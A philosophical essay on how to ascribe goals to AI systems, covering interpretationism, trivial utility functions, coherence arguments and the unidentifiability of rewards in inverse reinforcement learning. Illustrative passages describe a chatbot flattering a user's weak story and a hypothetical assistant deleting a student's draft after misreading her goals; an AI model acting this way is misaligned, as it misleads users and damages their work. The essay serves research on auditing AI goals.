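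Information is less helpful for ruling out a log that lists a desire for the score the program received in training for winning, rather than a desire to win. Wins and high scores always went together in training, so any activity that correlated with one correlated with the other. The use principle doesn't separate them either, because, like Stalnaker's definition, it ties desire to what a system's actions tend to bring about, and the program's moves would bring about both. One could still try to separate them by scoring wins as losses and seeing what the program does. But Chalmers grants that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies", and use seems to matter more for goals than for beliefs about a chessboard. The objection is therefore strongest against entries about goals, which someone checking what an AI system wants would most need.

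In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, however, Chalmers adopts a relative of interpretationism by attributing *quasi-desires* to language models. A system has a quasi-desire if one can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it has a real one. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers is only defining a term and makes no claim about what real desires are. Congdon gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

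Chalmers's definition requires an interpretation to make sense of a system's behaviour and help predict more of it, but doesn't obviously require that no other interpretation do so equally well. Taken literally, the definition would give the chess program both a quasi-desire to win and a quasi-desire to get the score. This is close to Lewis's more daring suggestion of attributing every attitude found in any acceptable interpretation. Even with an entirely correct log of quasi-desires, we could be unable to predict what the program would do if winning and getting the score required different moves.

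### Four goals for one chatbot

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak short story and asks if it is ready to send to a magazine. The chatbot calls the story lovely and suggests two small changes. At least four goals would explain this:

- It wants to predict the next token.
- It wants to satisfy the user.
- It wants to obtain what training rewarded.
- It wants to act as a certain character would, such as a kindly writing tutor.

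Two of these come from descriptions of training. Chalmers says the initial goal of language models is word prediction. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) stresses that developers optimise chatbots to score well on a reward model, a program that rates possible replies. But CoinRun showed that an agent may not pursue what its training rewarded, so neither description settles what the finished chatbot wants.

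Changing the conversation can distinguish between the four. Suppose the chatbot's earlier answers were careless and full of mistakes. If it wants to predict text, it should give another careless answer, because that is how such a conversation would probably continue. If it wants to satisfy the user, it should start answering carefully.

Suppose the reward model favoured long answers and this user has said she hates them. A chatbot that wants to satisfy her will answer briefly, while one that wants what training rewarded will write at length. Or suppose she would be happiest with praise, sincere or not. A chatbot that wants to satisfy her will praise the story, but one that wants to act like a scrupulously honest editor will tell her it isn't ready.

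Each ascription can also be interpreted so that no answer could count against it. Predicting the next token is a testable goal if it means writing what people would probably have written next. But if it means following the model's own probabilities, every answer achieves it, and the ascription only redescribes how the chatbot picks its words. The goal of acting as a character would is testable if we specify the character beforehand, but if we infer the character from the answers, a rude reply only shows that the character was rude. Similarly, if satisfying the user means giving her what she would want on reflection, an honest rejection can count as satisfying her.

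It is puzzling to say that a chatbot wants to obtain what training rewarded after its training has finished, since nobody is rewarding it any more. Perhaps it wants reward and believes that it might still be in training. If that belief never changes no matter what the chatbot sees, this claim is as hard to test as the claim that the corridor agent wants the coin and always believes it is in the last cell. Or perhaps the chatbot wants to give the kinds of answers that earned reward, even though no reward will follow. But unless we say which features of those answers it cares about, this adds little to the fact that training shaped it.

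The four might not all conflict, because they may describe different things. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of one conversation and distinct from the underlying model. If so, the model could want to predict text while the entity wants to satisfy the user, much as an actor can want applause while her character wants revenge. That would remove some of the conflict, but an auditor would have to decide whether to check the model or the entity. Learning what the entity in one conversation wants may also reveal little about what the entity in another conversation with the same model wants.

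### Over-ascription and make-believe

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too much. We could explain what a robot vacuum cleaner does by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but DeVita thinks this would not describe what is really going on inside it. Words like "want" suggest the psychological states of living things, and DeVita finds even explanations based on Chalmers's quasi-desires hollow.

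An interpretationist can reply that wanting requires no particular internal mechanism, only that the desire explain behaviour better than the alternatives do. Lederman and Mahowald deny on these grounds that a falling apple wants to reach the ground, because gravity predicts its fall more accurately and in more circumstances. A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because its program may be simple enough that we can predict its behaviour directly from the code. By contrast, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report in *AI Survival Stories* that at least one of them takes talk of AI systems' goals quite literally.

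DeVita instead proposes describing models in neutral terms. He uses "D-state" for a state that plays a role like that of desire. The system matches a query against its information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and returns the highest. This avoids loaded words but doesn't identify the goal. All four ascriptions to the chatbot could yield a ranking with "lovely story, two small changes" at the top, so the same four-way tie would remain, now between rankings.

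Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that what chatbots write is literally meaningless and that we treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. His main example is ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He took this as a sign of how easily people become deluded. Mallory thinks she could have been imagining that she was talking to someone without believing it.

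Mallory's theory is about the meaning of what chatbots write, and he limits it to the systems that existed when he wrote. It relies on standard theories of meaning, including the view that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also argue that these outputs have no meaning, because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example suggests a reply, since a copied sentence keeps its meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing.

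One could extend fictionalism to wants by saying that the chatbot wants to please the user only within the game. But Mallory also holds that make-believe can teach us about the real world. Telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot helps them find it, because Italy really is shaped like a boot. Similarly, if pretending that a chatbot wants to please people helps us predict what it will do in new conversations, there must be a real pattern in its behaviour. Interpretationists, unlike fictionalists, think that wanting something is just having such a pattern. Both still have to find out which description gives correct predictions when the prompt changes.

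## How any behaviour can be assigned a utility function

An interpretationist credits a system with a want when the want explains its behaviour well. Every system's behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't make "explains well" more exact by requiring that the behaviour maximise one.

### The trivial utility function

The corridor agent walks from cell 1 to cell 10. In doing so, it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it takes those nine steps and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the same method works for any behaviour, including walking in circles.

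A score for one history doesn't determine what the agent would do if someone moved the coin. A utility function can cover those cases too if it assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the agent's policy would choose, and 0 to the rest. If the policy always picks a definite action, following it from the start scores 1 wherever the coin is.

So if all we know about an agent is that it maximises some utility function, we know nothing about how it behaves. Some utility functions can still explain the agent better than others. We can only write down the trivial one if we already know what the agent does, so it can't help us predict anything. In Dennett's terms, it doesn't compress the behaviour, because it lists all of it. "It wants the coin" is much shorter and could turn out to be wrong.

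### The dispute over coherence arguments

The trivial function matters in a dispute about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do badly by its own standards. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, spending $150 to end up back at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any such failure that people could predict, so a highly capable agent should look coherent to us.

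Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion is empty because any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. The traveller, for example, may like going round in circles. The conclusion therefore doesn't imply that the agent is goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

Ngo largely sides with Shah, and thinks the answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole courses of events, no series of choices can be incoherent, because the agent may have wanted exactly that series. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, the traveller seems incoherent, but so do people with reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot would show whether they had succeeded. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, since it is older and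 remembers the trip. We can ignore those differences, but no coherence theorem requires us to. Ngo later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

I think the upshot for interpretation is that we cannot use incoherence to discover what an agent cares about.

 We call the traveller incoherent only because we have already assumed that it cares about money and about which city it is in.

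Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two replies to Shah. First, even if a utility maximiser could behave in any way, not every way need be equally likely. Second, behaviour that would be coherent for one agent may be incoherent for another with different preferences. In her example, Assistant-Bot agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could suppose it likes agreeing to things. But if it actually cares about gym access and money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change its preferences, and it will then behave differently.

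This reply requires an agent's preferences to be more than its behaviour so far. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Interpretationists can accept this example, because the couples would behave differently if, say, one partner gave in. They would object only to a claim that two agents had different preferences but would behave identically in all circumstances. Grace thinks there is some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but she doesn't know how strong it is and notes that it has not made humans coherent.

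*There are no coherence theorems* claims that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. If that claim is right, coherence arguments fail however outcomes are defined.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the underlying reward function from a policy or a record of behaviour. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, it usually discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later.

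*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a test that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for whether a reward function fits an optimal agent's policy. The function fits if, in every state, the action the policy picks leads to at least as much discounted reward as any other action would, assuming the agent follows the policy afterwards. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for every policy, because every action then leads to the same total.

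Amin and Singh add that no number of experiments can rule out a reward of zero, since an indifferent agent may do anything, including what an agent that wants the coin would do. We can test whether an agent is indifferent only if we assume something about how indifferent agents choose. If they are equally likely to go left or right at each step, for example, the probability of nine steps right in a row is 1 in 512.

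*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another unhelpful solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever action the policy picks in each state and no reward to the others. This is the trivial utility function applied at each step.

### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look like serious rivals but always recommend the same behaviour. Let R(s,a,s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, or *potential*, to each state, and define a new reward function:

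R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to its total. The second step, which γ discounts once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later state. After T steps, this leaves:

total under R′ = total under R + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and it shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. In either case, the two totals differ only by Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from a given starting point, so the best route under R is also the best under R′.

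For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with three cells gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, which ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials of the cells be 0, 5 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

Walking right is still optimal under the shaped function, even though the function, taken literally, describes an agent that loves the middle cell and hates reaching the end. Walking right from cell 1 earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, exactly as under the original function. The agent also can't gain by going back and forth to collect the 4.5 again, because each return to cell 1 earns −5, which is discounted to −4.5 and cancels the 4.5 from the step before.

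### What more observations can settle

If we only want to imitate an agent in situations where we have watched it, any reward function that fits its behaviour is enough. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting what the agent will do elsewhere requires knowing the specific rewards it faces. One way to choose among the functions that fit is to prefer the simplest, though which is simplest depends on the language we write them in. Another is to watch the agent in more environments.

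Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from constant rewards and from changes of scale, such as counting in cents instead of dollars. Experimental ambiguity arises when the environments tried so far don't separate two reward functions. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. We can tell these possibilities apart by building walls that make x very far away and y close.

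An experimenter with full control over where each action leads could measure every reward. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can test many states at once, and each test halves the range of possible values, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

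The method assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it arrives in. Real experimenters also have less control than it assumes, so Amin and Singh tried a version in which they could only place walls in a simulated 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that letting a person and a machine act together, so that the person can show what they want, does not remove the ambiguity if they share only one environment.

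Cao and colleagues assume a different kind of agent, which takes every action with some probability and favours better actions according to a known formula. Even if we know all these probabilities exactly, we can't recover the reward function from a single environment. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only ten independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten free numbers, which correspond to how much the agent values being in each state. Many standard algorithms return a single answer, but Cao and colleagues show that they rely on the unstated assumption that the agent ignores the future.

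Two policies are usually enough to remove this freedom if both come from the same reward function and either the discount factors or the effects of the actions differ enough. The rewards are then fixed up to a constant. The three-cell corridor shows why a different discount factor helps. If γ is lowered to 0.5 and the rewards in the table stay the same, an optimal agent with the original rewards still walks right. With the shaped rewards, walking right from cell 1 earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, while going back and forth forever earns about 2.67, so the agent never reaches the end.

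Changing the effects of actions would not distinguish those two functions, because they attach rewards to moves between particular cells. As Cao and colleagues report, Ng and his co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment of this kind. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching each reward to a state and an action, regardless of where the action leads. Amin and Singh instead attach rewards to states alone, which excludes the shaped function because it gives different rewards for being in cell 1 depending on where the agent came from. Both results therefore depend on an assumption about what kind of thing the agent can value.

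Joar Skalse and co-authors studied how much different kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories, leave uncertain about an agent's reward function. For an agent that randomises its actions by a known exponential formula, one remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Another is how an action's reward is spread over its possible results. If a jump is equally likely to land in either of two cells, the reward might be 1 in both, or 2 in one and 0 in the other. The average reward is the same, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases until the odds of landing in each cell change.

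All these results assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. If we also have to work out its errors, many more reward functions will fit the behaviour.

### Trading probability against utility

Amin and Singh's gambles also require the agent to believe the odds the experimenter sets. When we don't know what an agent believes, its choices often reveal only the product of a probability and a utility. Suppose an agent would give up something worth up to 5, but no more, to open a box that may contain a coin. It might value the coin at 10 and think the probability that it's there is 0.5, or value the coin at 20 and think the probability is 0.25. Either way, opening the box is worth 5 to the agent. To find out which is true, we can put the coin in plain view and see whether the agent would give up something worth 15 for it.

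That test relies on the coin being worth the same in both situations. But an agent may have *state-dependent utility*, which means that a prize's value depends on the circumstances in which the agent receives it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a coin if it rains and winning one if it stays dry. It may think rain and dry weather are equally likely and value a coin at 1 in both, or it may give rain a probability of 0.25 and value a coin at 2 in the rain and 2/3 when it is dry. Each bet is worth 0.5 on both accounts. Offering a coin for certain doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because the agent will still receive it either in the rain or in the dry. New evidence about the weather doesn't distinguish them either, as long as it favours rain equally strongly on both.

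*Representation theorems* don't solve this problem on their own. They show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some combination of probabilities and utilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. In Leonard Savage's version the probabilities are unique, but only if we stipulate that a prize has the same utility in every state, which the agent's preferences alone don't establish.

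Richard Jeffrey's version, for which Ethan Bolker proved the theorem, doesn't need a separate category of prizes, but it allows more than one assignment of probabilities and utilities. Suppose an agent considers two possibilities equally probable and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. We could instead give the better one a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, and the worse one a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The products are still 0.5 and −0.5, and the agent's preferences stay the same, although it now regards the better possibility as three times as likely as the worse one. The same method works for any number of possibilities with an average utility of zero and no utility as low as −2. We multiply each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the original utility, and divide each utility by the same amount. These alternatives are ruled out only if utilities have neither an upper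 nor a lower limit.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that an agent's preferences don't even show that its degrees of belief are probabilities. We could instead represent its degrees of belief on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1, and change the rule for combining them with utilities so that it yields the same preferences. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg went further, arguing that we can't use representation theorems to establish what degrees of belief and utilities are.

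Zynda's change of scale resembles the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so both representations arguably describe the same beliefs. It is harder to say this of Jeffrey's example, because thinking two things equally likely is different from thinking one of them three times as likely as the other. Lewis's principle of charity might help choose between the representations. If it has rained on half the days the agent has seen, a belief that rain has a probability of 0.5 makes more sense than one of 0.25. But this is a rule about what the agent ought to believe, and it doesn't follow from the agent's preferences.

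### Which differences appear in a new environment

Only some of these ambiguities lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference if the agent's run never ends, but it can change the agent's behaviour if the run can end. In the three-cell corridor, where the run ends at cell 3, adding 1 to each original reward would make walking to the end worth 2.8 and wandering forever worth 10, so the agent would avoid cell 3.

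| Difference between two accounts | Can they predict different behaviour? |
|---|---|
| All rewards multiplied by the same positive number | Never, if the agent always chooses optimally |
| A constant added to every reward | Only if episodes can end |
| Potential shaping, with zero potential at the end | Only if the discount factor changes |
| Reward spread differently over an action's results | Yes, if the odds of those results change |
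| Wanting the coin or wanting the end of the corridor | Yes, if they are in different directions |
| A coin worth 10 at probability 0.5, or 20 at 0.25 | Yes, if the agent can have the coin for certain |
| Probability traded against state-dependent utility | Never, if both accounts treat new evidence alike |

The trivial utility function and the reward of zero are hard to place in this table. The trivial function matches the policy in every situation because it is a copy of the policy, and a reward of zero can't be used to predict behaviour in any situation.

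Amin and Singh say that functions that produce the same behaviour in every environment are only different representations of the same incentives. That seems right for a change of scale, and probably for potential shaping at a fixed discount factor, even though the shaped function appears to describe an agent that hates reaching the end. It is less convincing when a difference in probabilities can be offset by a difference in state-dependent utilities. Two people may make all the same bets even though only one of them expects rain and would be surprised if it stayed dry.

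## Separating what a system wants from how it errs

Real agents make mistakes and often repeat them. When an agent leaves a coin behind, an observer has to decide whether it didn't want the coin or wanted it and made a mistake.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out this problem formally. They were writing about people, but their definitions apply to any agent. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It carries all of the agent's competence and all of its errors, including its false beliefs. A goal ascription is then a pair (p, R), and it fits an agent with policy π if

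p(R) = π

The corridor agent always steps right. This behavior fits a reward for reaching cell 10 combined with a planner that takes the shortest route. It also fits the third observer's account, a reward for the coin combined with a planner that always looks for it in the last cell.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

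1. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R.

Without assumptions about the planner, then, the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what it wants. Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems* because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions about the problem.

Amin and Singh's experimenter could separate two goals by moving the walls of a maze, but only because the agent always chose optimally. Without that assumption, a new maze may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann already let the observer know the agent's whole policy, which gives its action in every maze we might build. The planner in the proof returns that policy, so it matches the agent in the new maze too.

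In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain why requiring the planner to work the same way everywhere isn't enough to separate what a system wants from how it errs. An agent that always earns as much as possible under a reward function R always earns as little as possible under −R, which reverses the sign of every reward. "It maximises R" and "it minimises −R" are both uniform rules, and they predict the same actions in every maze.

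### Three degenerate pairs

Anyone who knows a policy can construct three pairs that fit it without learning anything about the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. For the corridor agent, they look like this:

| Pair | Reward for stepping right | Reward for stepping left | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Steps right whatever the rewards are |
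| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy: (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

All three pairs predict a step to the right in every cell. Read literally, the indifferent agent wants nothing and moves out of habit, the greedy agent wants only to do whatever it does, and the anti-greedy agent hates every step it takes and always picks the worse option. The indifferent and greedy agents always do as well as they could, but the anti-greedy agent falls short of its best by 1 at every step.

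### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

Suppose a helper wants to get the agent what it wants and has to act on a guess about R. The helper's *regret* is the difference between the best total reward available from a state s and the total it can expect from its own policy π:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that receive false reward signals. If R could be any reward function, then for every policy π:

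max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function.

The proof compares a reward function R with its negation, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any policy could earn under R, and let V be the total the helper's policy earns under R. The helper's regret is M − V if the true reward is R, and V − m if it is −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

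For example, suppose the helper must carry the agent to one end of the corridor, and the agent values one end at 1 and the other at −1. Choosing the wrong end loses 2 compared with choosing the right one. Choosing at random loses 1 on average whichever end the agent prefers, and favouring one end loses more than 1 on average if the agent prefers the other.

The bound describes the worst case, and the helper can't use it to estimate how likely that case is. It also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent.

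### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often deal with rival theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a chosen language. They then consider six basic operations:

- f₁ attaches a reward of zero to a planner.
- f₂ attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
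- f₃ applies a planner to its reward function, which gives a policy.
- f₄ reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
- f₅ turns a policy into the planner that always returns it.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward function for following it.

Applying f₃, f₅ and f₁ in that order turns any pair that fits π into the indifferent pair. Applying f₃, f₆ and f₂ turns it into the greedy pair, and then applying f₄ gives the anti-greedy pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these three sequences, nor f₄ by itself, ever adds more than c bits to the length of a pair's shortest program. How small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and one can invent languages that require an enormous c.

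Suppose c is 20 and the simplest pair that fits the policy is 1,000 bits long. Each sequence turns that pair into a degenerate one and adds at most 20 bits, so each of the three degenerate pairs is at most 1,020 bits long, which puts them among the simplest pairs available. Reversing both signs turns a sensible pair (p, R) into (−p, −R) and also adds at most 20 bits. Reversing them again restores the original pair and has the same limit, so the two pairs differ in length by at most 20 bits, although they attribute opposite goals.

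Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner can avoid the slow process of checking every action against the policy if it can read the reward function's code, because it can then find the copy of the policy inside and run it once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of this. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has a very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would still allow a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

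### What remains a conjecture

The paper proves Theorem 1, the fit of the three degenerate pairs, and both simplicity results for any c-reasonable language. These proofs place the degenerate pairs within c bits of the shortest pair, which might be the sensible one, so they don't show that simplicity favours a degenerate pair over a sensible one. On the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a sensible pair 20 bits shorter than a given rival would be about a million times as probable as that rival.

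Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need their Conjecture 9, that no reasonable pair for a human policy is close to the shortest. They give three arguments for it. The first is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of every such effect. The second is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so any particular division into wants and errors includes information about whoever made it. The third is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years and have not found one.

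The argument from biases is incomplete because a person's policy needs a long description, just as a sensible pair does. If a brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals with flawed methods, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain those goals and methods, and stating them separately would add little length. The long search for a rule isn't strong evidence either, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour itself. The variation in judgements seems more persuasive, because if two cultures divide the same behaviour into goals and errors differently, the shortest program can't match both divisions.

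Even if the conjecture is false, a sensible pair and its negation are still about equally simple, because in most programming languages "choose the highest" is no shorter than "choose the lowest".

### Normative assumptions and charity

People still often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this conclusion to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

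The principle of charity plays the same role by adding a premise about rationality that the behaviour doesn't supply. Charity excludes the anti-greedy pair, which makes the agent wrong at every step. Lewis's requirement that attitudes give an agent good reasons for what it does excludes the indifferent pair. But the greedy pair makes the agent perfectly rational, since the agent gets what it wants at every step. To exclude this pair, an interpreter also needs a premise about what an agent is likely to want or what is worth wanting.

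Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that simplicity cannot pick out, which suggests that the agent has a real reward function and that normative assumptions help us guess it. On that view, the tie between pairs is a case of underdetermination, where one pair is correct but the evidence doesn't settle which. For Davidson, charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, so a pair that violates it is not a serious candidate.

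Stalnaker's definition of desire excludes some pairs in a similar way. It implies that an agent that competently avoids an outcome doesn't want it, which rules out the negated pair for a competent agent. The definition helps less with an agent that only sometimes turns back for the coin, because either goal could be combined with a plausible error.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's errors may not reveal its goal. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims that anyone who knew a person's planner and policy could deduce the reward, but this can't be true of every planner. The indifferent planner, for example, returns the same policy for all rewards. Even with a perfectly rational planner, the ambiguities discussed earlier remain, such as potential shaping.

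### Learning an agent's biases

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If we assume she simply values the near future too much, we might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

To avoid assuming a particular bias, they trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrators planned while inferring their rewards. The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids, including shortsighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. One method trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards before using it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another used no known rewards from the demonstrators, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, which built in the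 assumption that the demonstrators were nearly rational.

The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal agent would obtain by pursuing it. Across all the demonstrators, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% of the maximum, and the method that started near optimal scored 86.4%. Assuming that every demonstrator was optimal gave a score of 67.0%, and assuming that all were *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose better actions with higher probability, gave 79.7%.

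The results for the optimal demonstrator show how little accurate predictions can reveal about a goal. Shah and colleagues also tested whether each method could predict the demonstrator's moves after they rearranged the walls:

| Method | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, some known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
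| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted moves most accurately inferred a nearly worthless reward, while the least accurate method inferred the best one. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult and may partly explain the exact model's low score. Still, an auditor who picked the method with the highest predictive accuracy would have inferred the wrong goal.

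### Assuming near-rationality

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the planner's assumed rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of rules fails if the observer gets the discount factor wrong. One reason is potential shaping, as in the three-cell corridor.

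Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward by at most a stated amount ε, without specifying exactly how it errs. They keep every reward function that meets this condition. Suppose an agent reaches the coin in nine runs out of ten. On average, it falls short by 0.1 if reaching the coin is worth 1, but by 0.9 if missing it is worth 1. Setting ε to 0.2 therefore excludes the theory that the agent wants to miss the coin.

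Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that, with varied enough demonstrators and tight enough limits, the set can come close to the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. A constant reward always survives, so the method needs further rules to remove it. Someone also has to supply ε, but it is hard to know how far an agent falls short of its goal before knowing the goal. The method also relies on the demonstrators sharing a reward function, which separately trained networks may not do.

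### Looking inside

Two planners that produce the same policy may work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and call because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand.

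If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to separate what she wants from how she errs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

This works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest. The number labeled as Alice's chance of winning in the second version could actually track Bob's chance. In that case, she is calling because she expects to win, and the same code belongs to someone who wants money. Inspecting the code can show that a quantity exists and how it affects the choice, but we still have to establish what it represents.

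### From people to trained models

Theorem 1, the regret bound and the two simplicity results apply to trained models as well as people, because their proofs don't use any facts about human beings. But the arguments for Conjecture 9 concern human biases and human disagreements about rationality, and they don't show that every network's sensible pair is complex. For a chess program that explicitly scores positions and searches for the highest score, the goal and the planner may well be the shortest description of its play. The conjecture is more plausible for a language model trained on human writing, which may have picked up many human biases.

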